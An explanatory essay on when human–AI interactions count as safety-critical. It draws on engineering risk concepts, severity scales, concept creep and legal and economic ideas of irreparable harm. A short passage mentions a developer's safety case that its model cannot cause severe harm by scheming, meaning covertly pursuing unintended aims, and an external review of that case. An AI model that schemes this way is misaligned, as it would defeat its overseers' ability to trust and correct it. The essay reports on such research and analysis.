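# What makes a human–AI interaction safety-critical: severity, irreparable harm and the role of the human

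## What does it mean to call a human–AI interaction safety-critical?

An interaction between a person and an AI system is safety-critical when it could cause severe, irreparable harm that the system must therefore actively prevent. The term comes from engineering, where it has long been used for aircraft controls, pacemakers and reactor shutdown systems. Applying it to chatbots and other systems that work mostly through words is recent, and there is no agreed test for which of their uses qualify. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Andrea Bajcsy, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Jaime Fisac, an engineer at Princeton, proposed a definition for generative AI based on concepts that safety engineers had used for decades.

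### Harm, hazard and risk

In one of their examples, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot recommends putting a bowl in the microwave, and the child picks a metal one, which can spark and start a fire.

*Harm* is the injury or damage itself, such as a burnt hand or a burnt kitchen. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes international standards for electrical equipment, defines it in its vocabulary entry *harm* (2013) as "physical" injury to people, damage to their health, or damage to property or the environment. IADC's *Harm*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, reproduces a 2014 wording that omits "physical". The omission matters for machines that talk, because conversation can cause psychological injury.

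The *hazard* is the condition that could lead to harm, here a metal bowl in the oven and a child about to press start. A hazard may pass without hurting anyone, for example if a parent walks in and takes the bowl out. *Severity* is how bad the harm is for those who suffer it, regardless of its likelihood, so a scorched oven wall is much less severe than a house fire. *Likelihood* is how probable the harm is. IEC's entry *risk* (2013) defines *risk* as the combination of probability and severity.

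The oldest way to combine the likelihood and severity of harm is to multiply them. *Definitions and Terminology*, a glossary chapter from Peter Ladkin's safety-engineering group, traces this method to a Royal Society paper by Abraham de Moivre in 1711 and defines risk as the expected value of harm. By this definition, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fire costing £100,000 equals the certain loss of a £100 oven, since the expected loss in both cases is £100. Few householders would consider the two equal. The glossary warns that averages mislead where rare, extreme events cause much of the damage. It also points out that different harms need not share a unit, so deaths, disabilities and repair bills can be listed separately without converting one into another.

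### What engineers mean by the label

Engineers judge whether a system is safety-critical by the consequences of its failure. Knight (2002), in *Safety Critical Systems*, gives the customary meaning as systems whose failure might endanger life, cause substantial economic loss or do extensive environmental damage. He thinks the intuitive notion works about as well: we depend on the system for our well-being, and the consequences of its failure would be unacceptable. Somebody has to judge which consequences are unacceptable. Ladkin, discussing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from accidents or losses, reports her view that systems science cannot be used to determine what counts as a loss, so we have to stipulate it.

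Knight, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, wanted the term "safety-critical" to cover much more than aircraft and pacemakers. A long outage of the 911 emergency line would kill people, even though telephone equipment doesn't injure anyone directly. On 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service switched all at once from manual to computer-aided dispatch. The new system worked at first but became essentially useless as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that deaths or injuries followed. He also includes software used to design things. Structural engineers assume that the analysis program NASTRAN gives correct results, so an error in it could lead to a defective bridge.

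*Safety Critical*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, uses the term more narrowly, for things whose failure could "directly" result in death, serious injury or major damage. The word "directly" would exclude most chatbot errors, because a person usually has to read the output and act on it before anything happens. Knight's reading is more useful here, because an error can still cause harm when a person has to act on it first, whether an engineer trusts a wrong stress calculation or a parent trusts a wrong dose.

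The IEC takes a similar approach in its basic guide to IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and software systems that carry out safety functions. The guide, IEC (2004), uses the term "safety-related" and applies it to decision-support tools whose errors affect safety. Its example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. A hazard analysis determines what the protection must do: when an operator lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the protection must be. The required dependability rises with the severity of the possible injury, from a bruise to an amputated hand, and with how often operators lift the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. This machine needs level 2 on a four-level scale of *safety integrity*. The standard does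 not apply to systems that need less than level 1.

The label "safety-critical" normally applies to a system in a particular use, rather than to an object by itself. According to the IEC, engineers cannot determine safety without considering the whole system and its environment. *Definitions and Terminology* likewise attributes risk to the behaviour of a system in given circumstances. On Knight's account, a compiler is safety-critical if programmers use it to build a safety-critical product.

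This is awkward for anyone responsible for a general-purpose tool. In May 1996 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission alerted reactor operators to 150 reported errors in two structural-analysis programs. According to Knight, the Commission did not know how the plants had used those programs in their safety analyses, so it could not tell which of the errors mattered.

The published edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. The scope of its successor mentions AI, and voting on the new edition closes on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). Under draft text from BSI, the British standards body, the standard would apply directly to one class of AI software and to a second class only in combination with a separate technical specification. Even so, the blade example depends on somebody listing in advance what an operator can do to a cover, and nobody can write such a list for a conversation.

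### The definition by Bajcsy and Fisac

Bajcsy and Fisac define safety as "the continued satisfaction of the human's critical needs at all times". A critical need is something a person must not lose, such as life or protection from financial ruin. They call a human–AI system safety-critical when such a need could be violated during the interaction. On their account, the AI's decisions must therefore actively prevent any violation.

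Unlike Knight's definition, which starts from failure, this one does not require anything to fail. *Definitions and Terminology* defines a failure as a system not performing its required or expected function. The chatbot in the kitchen arguably did perform its function, since it gave usable cooking advice to a child who then reached for the wrong bowl. A reviewer who read only the reply might find nothing wrong with it. The danger lies in the reply together with what the child does next, which is why Bajcsy and Fisac argue that nobody can judge an AI's outputs in isolation. To prevent the harm in their example, the chatbot only has to specify a microwave-safe bowl before the child goes to the cupboard.

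The words "at all times" also rule out averaging over one conversation or a million, so a thousand good recipes do not offset one that causes a kitchen fire.

"Control" in this literature means control engineering, the discipline behind autopilots, power grids and automatic braking, in which engineers design systems to stay within limits while they run. It does not mean a user's authority over a chatbot, or the research programme called "AI control", which is about containing models that might work against their operators. A typical problem is a car approaching stopped traffic on a highway. Accelerating may not cause an immediate collision, but it can leave too little road to brake in later. The system therefore needs to prevent harm actively, because it may be too late to act once a breach is visible. Control engineers usually use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces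 it if it would make the harm unavoidable.

### Values and needs

Much of the work on making language models behave well concerns *values*, the preferences people reveal through ratings and examples. Bajcsy and Fisac keep values as the objective that the system tries to maximize. They add *needs* as hard constraints, which an action must meet however well it scores.

They mention severe allergy as an example of a need, and an example with invented numbers shows why the distinction between needs and preferences matters. Suppose an assistant is choosing dinner for a woman whom peanuts could send into anaphylactic shock. She loves satay, which scores 10 for enjoyment, and quite likes risotto, which scores 6. The designer has treated the allergy as a preference, with a penalty of 1,000 points for a reaction. A restaurant offers a peanut-free satay that still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of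 causing a reaction. The expected penalty is one point, so the satay wins by 9 to 6. The designer can raise the penalty, but a sufficiently enjoyable dish could still outweigh any finite penalty. If the designer treats the allergy as a need instead, the assistant rules out the satay before scoring and uses enjoyment only to rank the remaining dishes.

People trade safety for pleasure every day. Germans continue to drive, for example, although *Definitions and Terminology* puts the chance of dying on German roads at roughly 1 in 15,000 per year. But a driver takes that risk for herself, while the assistant with the penalty takes a risk on behalf of the diner, who may never learn of it. Bajcsy and Fisac's framework allows for this difference, since designers may exclude from the safety claim harmful acts that a person commits while aware of the consequences.

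A harder objection is that the risotto might also contain a trace of peanut, so a hard constraint, read literally, could leave the assistant with nothing to recommend. Bajcsy and Fisac partly concede this objection. Because learned models are approximate, they expect statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which are weaker than the guarantees other branches of engineering can aspire to. In practice, the constraint therefore allows some risk. It still differs from the penalty because whoever sets the acceptable level of risk does so without considering how good the satay is.

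None of this helps if the system has no way of registering the need. Bajcsy and Fisac sort the possible routes by whether a need is shared or personal, and whether anyone has stated it:

- Designers can write shared needs in as explicit rules.
- A model may absorb unstated common-sense needs, such as not being electrocuted, from its training data.
- Users can state personal needs, as with the allergy.
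- A future system might infer from someone's behaviour that a topic distresses them, though they have never mentioned it.

They support the common-sense route with a few trials of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. It identified a metal bowl in a microwave as a hazard, and it identified the potential for harm in a chat where an AI talks a child through making popcorn. They rightly call this evidence anecdotal. It is also much easier to notice a hazard when asked about it than to notice it unprompted while giving a recipe.

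### Why the unit is the interaction

The same model may draft a menu and advise on a drug dose. A mistake in the menu might make dinner dull, but a mistake in the dose could kill someone. A single label on the model would therefore be too strict for menus or too lax for doses. The model's developer is in roughly the same position as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1996, able to list the errors without knowing their consequences.

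An interaction can become safety-critical after it has started. Planning a menu does when the user mentions that a guest carries an adrenaline pen, because the wrong dish could cause a severe allergic reaction. The risk also depends on who the user is. A suggested dose is less risky when it goes to a pharmacist who checks it against a reference book than when it goes to a parent alone at two in the morning, even if the wording is identical.

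The word "possible" makes the definition very broad. Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, "including appropriately pessimistic instances", and with a sufficiently unlucky or reckless user, almost any open-ended chat could end in injury. *Definitions and Terminology* identifies the same problem in a rival definition of hazard, which covers anything that would be enough to cause an accident when combined with a state the environment could plausibly reach. Without a lot of refinement, that definition makes every routine airline flight a hazard, because a storm could occur. If every conversation with a chatbot is safety-critical, the label no longer helps anyone decide where to direct safety efforts. Bajcsy and Fisac address this by stating operating assumptions, the conditions and human behaviour under which a safety claim is supposed to hold. That helps,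 but somebody still has to decide how much pessimism is appropriate.

Applying the definition to a real deployment therefore means answering five questions. How severe must a loss be before avoiding it counts as a critical need? Can anyone repair it afterwards? (Bajcsy and Fisac write that the damage is "often irreparable", which leaves open whether it has to be.) What can the person in the exchange still do to avert the harm? How could the exchange lead to that harm? How likely is it to do so? The metal bowl is one of the easier cases. A fire can kill, and nobody can undo a death. A child alone in the kitchen may not know to stop the oven. Leaving out one adjective could lead to the fire, and the likelihood depends largely on which bowls are in the cupboard.

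## Which harms are severe enough to count?

Safety engineers usually grade severity on a short scale of named categories. The US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E*, includes one. The current version of the standard is an amended one, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). The Department of the Air Force (2026) still refers to it in a supplement to safety rules issued in May.

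*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) adapted the scale to general-purpose AI models such as GPT-3. It kept death and permanent total disability at the top, dropped the dollar figures and added harms a machine can cause with words.

| Category | Military standard: people | Military standard: money | Khlaaf: general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
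| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | $10 million or more | Death, permanent total disability, "direct harm", or significant loss of systems or assets |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | $1 million to just under $10 million | Incitement, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may cause mental or physical harm; consequential error for many people; considerable asset loss |
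| 3. Marginal (Khlaaf: major) | Injury or illness costing at least one working day | $100,000 to just under $1 million | Injury or consequential error for a few people; moderate asset loss |
| 4. Negligible (Khlaaf: minor) | Injury or illness costing no working day | Under $100,000 | Injury or error without long-term harm; negligible asset loss |

Any one of these consequences puts a hazard in the category. Both scales also grade environmental damage by its extent and whether it is reversible.

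### What a category decides and what it hides

Engineers pair the severity category with one of five frequencies, from frequent to improbable, to decide which hazards to deal with first. This gives 20 possible ratings. In one of Khlaaf's sample entries, the training data for a skin-cancer classifier under-represent some groups, so the classifier may report a cancer on darker skin as benign. She rates this hazard 2B, critical and probable. But a missed skin cancer can kill, and her definitions put death in category 1. The rating depends on how far ahead the assessor looks, and a lower one could lead engineers to deal with other hazards first.

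The military scale rates both one death and a thousand deaths as catastrophic. Two people in hospital with injuries that heal count as marginal, because the critical category starts at three people in hospital. The scale also uses lost working days, which are a sensible measure for a military workforce but not for a scalded six-year-old, who doesn't work. The money thresholds are also a matter of choice. The 2012 edition raised them, so a loss of the same size could fall into a lower category even though it did as much harm.

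The World Health Organization's patient safety scale grades harm to an individual patient as none, mild, moderate, severe or death, based on symptoms, the treatment needed and any lasting loss of function. Because it rates harm to one person, it suits a conversation with a single user better than the military scale does, but it doesn't cover financial harm, such as the loss of someone's savings.

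Khlaaf's additions do cover conversation, but they put manipulation, which is a way of causing harm, on a scale that otherwise grades how bad the harm is. Manipulation that may cause a few sleepless nights would therefore share a category with manipulation that may cause a lasting breakdown. She also puts "direct harm" in the top category without defining it.

Even with clear definitions, people disagree about where a case belongs. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. The database's curators often gave the same incident different severity ratings because they had incomplete information. Vei and colleagues prefer rankings to numerical scores because a ranking doesn't require agreement about how much worse one harm is than another.

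Rankings are safer only if nobody does arithmetic with them. Each step up the military scale multiplies the money threshold by ten. Suppose one accident costs $10 million (category 1) and another costs $100,000 (category 3). Their average category is 2, the same as for two accidents costing $1 million each, but the first pair costs $10.1 million in total and the second pair costs $2 million.

### How "safety" widened

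A severity scale depends on a list of things worth protecting. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) use the traditional list from safety science, which consists of human health, property and the environment. Safety science is the discipline behind standards such as IEC 61508. Health includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as well as broken bones and burns.

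Bajcsy and Fisac, by contrast, give as examples of people whose critical needs have gone unmet those who end up "physically injured, financially ruined, socially ostracized, or psychologically harmed". Ostracism was not on the older list. Financial ruin is partly new, because engineers have long counted monetary losses but mostly had damaged equipment in mind rather than a user's rent money. The older list included psychological harm only in its severe forms. Bajcsy and Fisac don't specify how severe it must be, and one of their examples of a harm that a chatbot might fail to detect is the effect of a racist microaggression. They define safety by a person's needs, which excludes damage to the environment and, read strictly, harm to people outside the conversation, such as a neighbour whose flat catches fire too.

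Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, describe this kind of change as "concept creep". The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term in 2016 for the way words about harm gradually come to cover more. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. People later applied the word to new settings, such as offices and the internet, which Haslam calls horizontal creep. They also applied it to milder conduct, such as unintentional or one-off acts, which he calls vertical creep.

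Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded both horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. The new kinds include systemic injustice and the possible extinction of humanity. A discussion paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets among the harms that safe systems should avoid. The threshold for harm to health has also dropped, from trauma towards low mood, loneliness and dependence on a chatbot. Fearnley and Habli attribute much of the change to the technology itself, because earlier machines had neither the reach nor the conversational ability to cause some of these harms. Concern for vulnerable users also lowers the threshold, since an effect that is mild for most people can be serious for a few.

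Their evidence consists of selected papers, policy documents and public statements. It shows that researchers and governments use the wide sense, but not how common that use is. They chose one definition of safety as a baseline and concede that safety scientists have others.

### A narrow list or a wide one?

Critics of the wide sense fear that it will make safety unmanageable. John Tasioulas, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the 2023 summit's declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US workplace-safety agency to also prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. Fearnley and Habli add that a loose definition makes it easier for developers to present gains in a model's general ability as progress on safety, a practice known as "safetywashing".

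Treating critical needs as hard constraints gives a further reason to keep the list short. Bajcsy and Fisac's *failure set* contains every situation in which a critical need has gone unmet. Their *safe set* contains every situation from which the system can still avoid the failure set, whatever the person does within the operating assumptions. Adding needs to the list can enlarge the failure set, which would either leave the safe set unchanged or shrink it, possibly until it is empty.

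Suppose a man describes a changing mole to a chatbot. If avoiding death is a critical need, the chatbot has to tell him to see a doctor soon. If avoiding distress is also a critical need, it must not frighten him, but any honest version of that advice might, so no reply satisfies both constraints. If the designer instead treats his distress as a preference, the chatbot can give the warning and choose the kindest wording for it.

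A companion chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to drop her remaining friends can do serious damage without injuring her physically. A list of harms that covers only physical injury and property damage would leave this out, which is one reason to use a wider list. Fearnley and Habli think a broader view also helps engineers see how different risks interact. It could also improve safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use, because developers would have to state which harms they had considered and for whom.

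Defenders of the narrow list can reply that a harm may be serious without being a safety issue. Societies have employment tribunals, consumer law and research ethics to deal with many of the harms the list leaves out. This argument is stronger for a biased hiring tool than for the teenager, because tribunals and courts act after the harm has happened and nobody else is present in her conversation.

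Separating the kind of harm from its degree resolves much of the disagreement. A designer could include any kind of harm but require it to be grave for the person who suffers it. Social harm, for example, would count if someone lost every friend, but not if they had an awkward lunch. Neither Fearnley and Habli nor Bajcsy and Fisac propose this rule. Its drawback is that an injustice spread across a million people may not gravely harm any of them, so the rule would leave it to other institutions. That seems acceptable for a test of individual interactions, but the rule would be a poor basis for AI policy as a whole.

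Fearnley and Habli ask people to state which sense of "safety" they are using, and do not choose between the lists themselves. They warn that treating everything as a safety issue would make the term useless in practice, but that keeping to the traditional list would miss real harms.

### When the same loss is a nuisance or ruin

If a loss must be grave to count, we have to ask whose loss it is. Bajcsy and Fisac think the outcomes an innocuous-looking chatbot could cause include irreparable financial loss from poor investment advice. Suppose a chatbot recommends a speculative investment, and two users each put in $4,000 and lose all of it.

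A dentist with $80,000 in savings loses $4,000 of it on an investment and cancels a holiday. A care worker between jobs loses the same amount from savings of $4,300. She needs $3,000 for rent, food and medicine over the two months before her first wages from a new job arrive. Her savings would have covered that, but now she has only $300. She may lose her home, and possibly the new job with it.

Both losses are negligible on the military scale, where each would have to be 25 times as large to reach the next category. Measuring the loss as a share of savings is better but still unreliable, because an investor who loses half of $10 million has $5 million left. Severity depends on whether the person can still pay for necessities. By that test, the care worker's loss is ruinous unless somebody can lend her the $2,700, while the dentist's is only a nuisance.

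The chatbot receives the same request from both users. It could ask whether the user could manage if all the money disappeared, which would take a few seconds and would probably distinguish the two. A scale that a designer fixes in advance for an average user cannot distinguish them. Such a scale has the same problem with psychological harm, because, as Fearnley and Habli note, the effect depends heavily on how vulnerable the person already is.

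### Harm to one person and harm to society

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, may mean something much larger by "severe harm". In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found that the safety case never defined severe harm.

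According to the review, DeepMind described severe harms in a separate paper as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". The company added that society, not DeepMind, should judge whether a given harm is severe.

This objection has some merit, because a company that decided how many deaths were too many would be judging its own case. But the reviewers reply that society has not reached a consensus, and until it does the developer has to state the scale of harm that its argument covers. They are right that nobody outside the company could check the argument otherwise, since a claim that a model cannot cause severe harm might be true for one threshold and false for another.

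The reviewers used their own threshold, which counts a single incident as severe if it causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They did not apply it consistently, because one of the two cases they cite to show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth falls below it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 meets the threshold, having crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The trading firm Knight Capital, however, lost a little more than $460 million in 2012, after a bad software deployment sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes.

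A wrong dose that kills one patient is catastrophic on the military scale but far below severe on the reviewers' scale. A developer deciding whether to deploy a model may reasonably want to know whether it could contribute to a disaster, but passing that test doesn't show whether a patient should trust the model with an insulin dose. An interaction is safety-critical because of what one person could lose, so the threshold for individual harm is the relevant one here.

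Small losses can also add up. If 250,000 people each lost $4,000 on the same bad advice, the total would be $1 billion. The reviewers' definition could cover these losses only if the 250,000 separate conversations counted as a "single incident", which is unclear.

### Who specifies the critical needs?

Someone has to specify for the system what each person must not lose. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish situations in which a need has gone unmet from those in which the AI infers that it may have. A driver-assistance system can detect a collision directly. A chatbot usually cannot observe what has happened to its user, so in practice designers can only require it to avoid situations it identifies as failures. If the system has no information about a need, it can fully meet that requirement while the person comes to harm.

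They say little about how each of their four routes for learning about needs might go wrong.

Designers can build in rules for needs that everyone shares. Bajcsy and Fisac's example is Constitutional AI, a method in which developers train a model to identify responses that are "harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous, or illegal". The list doesn't rank harms by severity, so a tasteless joke and instructions for a lethal dose could both violate the rule. More precise rules have gaps. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car must not cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. An engineer can test this rule, but it doesn't protect a motorcyclist riding slightly over the limit, however severe his injuries would be. A rule that required a warning before investments above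 $10,000 would not have covered the care worker.

Common sense covers many cases that no designer listed. GPT-4 found several problems in the popcorn conversation that Bajcsy and Fisac gave it, including an unsuitable bowl, trapped steam and too long a cooking time. It had to say whether harm was possible, but not whether the harm was serious enough to act on. A system that treated every possible harm as a violated need would interrupt constantly. Newer models may judge severity much better, but they can't tell from common sense about what people generally need that a particular person has $4,300 and no income for two months.

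The user is the simplest source of that information, since she can state a need, correct the system's output or label a reply as harmful. But she may not know about a need, as with an allergy that has never caused a reaction, or may have no reason to mention it. Someone who asks for a biscuit recipe for a school fair may not think of other children's allergies. Corrections also tend to come too late for the user who makes them. If she labels a recipe as harmful after an allergic reaction, she may protect the next person, but she has already been harmed.

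Inferring personal needs from behaviour could reach people whom the other routes miss, but errors would be common if such needs are rare. In a hypothetical group of 10,000 users, 100 have an undisclosed need to avoid a certain subject. A system that detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 90 people correctly and 495 by mistake, so about 85% of its flags would be wrong. It might steer hundreds of people away from a subject they wanted to discuss, without their knowing why. Users may also object to the monitoring itself, and a company that can detect vulnerability could exploit it.

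Bajcsy and Fisac's taxonomy does not rank the four routes, which can conflict. If a user writes that she no longer cares what happens to her, her explicit personal statement contradicts a need that designers would reasonably treat as universal. Designers could sensibly let users add needs but not cancel the shared ones. A mountaineer who asks for a dangerous route and no lectures is a harder case, because adults may take risks that they understand. If designers leave such choices outside the safety claim, the system has to judge whether the mountaineer understands the consequences, often only from how he phrased the question.

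## When is a harm irreparable?

Other people can sometimes repair a grave loss. If a banking assistant sends a man's savings to a stranger and the bank returns the money within the hour, he suffers little more than a bad fright. Bajcsy and Fisac say only that the damage in safety-critical interactions is "often irreparable", and people use "irreparable" to mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of the word

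A harm can be irreparable in three senses, each of which can hold without the others. It is *irreversible* if nobody can restore the earlier state. It is *uncompensable* if neither money nor anything else can make up for it. A situation has passed a *point of no return* if the harm has not happened yet but no available action can prevent it.

Suppose a household assistant has booked a scrapyard to collect a woman's fridge tomorrow, and she wants to keep it. Crushing the fridge would be irreversible, but she could repair the loss by buying an equally good one for £150. She can also prevent the loss by cancelling the booking before the van arrives.

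Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a man that he can suddenly stop taking a medicine. If he does, he will have three weeks of severe pain and then recover completely. A court could award him money for the pain, but few people would accept that the money made up for it. The harm is uncompensable, although a pharmacist can still prevent it if the man is still taking the tablets.

A driver sliding on ice at walking pace towards a parked car has passed the point of no return, because neither the brakes nor the steering has any effect. But the harm is easy to repair, since a garage can replace the dented bumper and her insurer will pay.

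Strictly speaking, a harm is irreparable if nobody can undo it or adequately compensate for it. The harms in the fridge and bumper cases are reparable, but the three weeks of pain are not, because recovering doesn't undo the suffering. The point of no return matters separately, because it is the last moment when a system can usefully act.

### What US courts ask

American lawyers usually call a harm irreparable when money damages would be inadequate. A person who wins a case normally receives money for harm already done. Irreparable harm may instead justify an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, which can prevent the harm.

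The Supreme Court's test is less tidy than that. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a judgment that WIPO, the UN's intellectual-property agency, reproduces in its legal database, the Court required a plaintiff to show four things:

- It has suffered an irreparable injury.
- Money damages and similar remedies cannot adequately compensate for that injury.
- The balance of hardships between the two sides justifies an injunction.
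- An injunction would not damage the public interest.

Irreparable injury and inadequate damages are separate requirements on the list, with no explanation of how they differ. If "irreparable" meant "irreversible", the crushed fridge would meet the first requirement but not the second. If it meant "uncompensable", the two requirements would be the same.

In the case, a jury found that eBay had infringed a patent on an online marketplace. The trial court refused an injunction, partly because the owner had been willing to license the patent, which suggested that money would be enough. The appeals court then ordered one under a general rule that courts should grant injunctions against infringement except in unusual cases. The Supreme Court rejected both approaches. A university researcher might license a patent and still suffer an injury that damages couldn't repair. Justice Anthony Kennedy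 wrote in a concurring opinion that damages may well be sufficient for a firm that uses patents mainly to extract fees. The same infringement can therefore cause irreparable harm to one owner but not to another.

Courts also call some harms irreparable because they are hard to value. Some payment would fully cover most patent losses, but a judge may have no reliable way to work out how much. *Irreparable Harm from Patent Infringement*, an article in the *Criterion Journal on Innovation*, cites a 2012 opinion by Judge Randall Rader, who thought a harm could be irreparable even if a court could calculate an award when pressed. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2017), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein writes that a loss may be irreparable because nothing can restore the earlier state, because what can be done isn't enough, or perhaps because outsiders can never know whether it is enough.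 This last problem would be common with psychological harm from a chatbot. If months of conversation deepened a woman's depression, nobody could know how she would have felt otherwise, so nobody could tell when she had returned to that state.

Showing that a harm is irreparable doesn't settle whether a court should prevent it. In the Supreme Court case *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (Justia, 2008), environmental groups wanted to limit the US Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, arguing that it could permanently deafen whales and other marine mammals. The Court held that a plaintiff who wants an injunction before trial must show that irreparable injury is likely, not just possible. It then ruled that, even if the groups had shown this, the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the injury.

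Both parts of the ruling differ from Bajcsy and Fisac's approach. Likelihood is separate from irreparability, since a whale's permanent deafness would be just as irreparable if it were rare. The Court was also willing to trade an irreparable harm against other interests, whereas Bajcsy and Fisac treat a critical need as a limit that the system may not trade away. Injunction law therefore helps identify irreparable harms, but it is a poor guide to what a safety-critical system should do about them.

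According to ELR's summary of *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989), a federal appeals court held that officials create a potentially irreparable risk when they approve a project without properly considering its environmental effects, because the project becomes harder to stop later. The reasoning was partly psychological. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) quotes Stephen Breyer, who wrote the opinion, on an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". So a point of no return can be psychological. A man who has resigned on a chatbot's advice and told all his colleagues probably won't withdraw his notice, even if he still can.

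### Remedy in human-rights assessments

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, say companies should judge the severity of an impact by its scale (how grave it is), its scope (how many people it affects) and its "irremediable character". A 2012 guide from the UN's human-rights office explains this last term as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, their situation before the impact. Because an equivalent situation is enough, compensation can count as a remedy, so the woman with a replacement fridge has had hers. The guide adds that an impact can be severe on one of the three grounds alone, so a single death counts even though its scope is one person.

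The Principles also cover harms that delay would make irremediable. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with these or with the most severe impacts. Suppose a lender discovers that its model wrongly refused 500 loans last year, and that its chatbot has given 20 customers the wrong deadline for appealing against eviction. If the real deadline is Friday, the lender should telephone the 20 customers first, because it can reconsider the loans next month.

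HUDERIA is a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2024. It considers scale, scope and reversibility alongside probability. The EU's AI Act also refers to reversibility in its criteria for adding high-risk uses. "Reversibility" suggests restoring the earlier state. An assessor who took the word literally could rate the crushed fridge as worse than the Guiding Principles would, and could rate the three weeks of pain as mild because the man recovers.

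### The value of being able to withdraw

Economists have a separate argument for taking extra care before doing something irreversible. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to clear-cut logging when nobody yet knows which would be worth more. Preserving the forest for now keeps open the option of logging it later, while clear-cutting it rules out preservation. As Sunstein reports, they concluded that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision should be reduced to account for the options it destroys. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open *option value*. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year, showing that people who replace uncertain returns with their averages will choose irreversible actions too often.

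For example, suppose a company is considering a deployment that would last two periods. In each period, it would earn 10 if the system is good (probability 0.7) and lose 20 if the system is bad (probability 0.3). After the first period, everyone learns whether the system is good or bad, even if the company has not deployed it.

| Choice | Expected result, period 1 | Expected result, period 2 | Total |
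|---|---|---|---|
| Start now, with no way to withdraw | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wait, then start only if the system is good | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Start now, and withdraw if the system is bad | 1 | 7 | 8 |

Running the system for one period without knowing its quality has an expected result of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Running it only if it turns out to be good has an expected result of 0.7 × 10 = 7. A company that used averages throughout would ignore what it was going to learn and value waiting at only 1. It would therefore start at once and accept an expected total of 2, when it could have had 7 by waiting. If the company can withdraw the system, starting now becomes the best choice. The ability to withdraw is worth 6 because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 20 in the second period.

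The argument depends on learning something while waiting. If only deployment would reveal whether the system was good, waiting would be worth 1, and launching permanently at once would be better. A trial on a tenth of the users would solve this problem if it were large enough to reveal whether the system was good. Even if the company could never withdraw the trial, the expected total would be 6.5. The first period would contribute 0.1. In the second, launching fully if the system was good would add an expected 7, and the 30% chance that the trial users were stuck with a bad system would subtract 0.6.

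In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein turned this reasoning into a principle for regulators. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. For an AI system, that could mean releasing it more slowly, or keeping the old telephone line staffed so that people can go back to it.

However, withdrawing a system doesn't undo the harm it has already done. The best strategy in the table still carries a 30% chance of losing 20 in the first period. The company can absorb that loss if it is a lower profit, but if it is somebody's death, withdrawing the system afterwards can't repair it, and choosing 8 over 7 is the kind of averaging that hard constraints are meant to prevent. A developer can use option value to decide how cautiously to commit to a deployment, but even a reversible deployment can cause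 irreparable harm.

### Is every act irreversible?

Sunstein raises an objection to the idea of irreparable harm. Time runs in one direction, so every loss is irreversible in some sense. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can never have that afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how we describe it, and if we describe it narrowly enough, every act is irreversible.

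One view is that people who worry about irreversible harm mean a change that is large, bad and practically permanent. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody proposes special precautions against it. On this view, irreversibility makes a serious harm more serious but matters little on its own. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree, because people can restore some damaged forests at great expense and others only over centuries.

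The economic reply is based on what someone gives up by committing before the facts are known. Jones has lost his afternoon, but unlike the logger, he can choose again tomorrow using what he has learned.

Sunstein's other reply comes from environmental ethics. Some goods, he says, such as species, friendships and children, differ in kind from money and from each other, so nothing else can replace them when they are lost. He doesn't claim that such goods are infinitely valuable, and points out that parents take some precautions for their children but not every possible one. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) applies the same two conceptions, economic and ethical, beyond the environment to public health and medicine.

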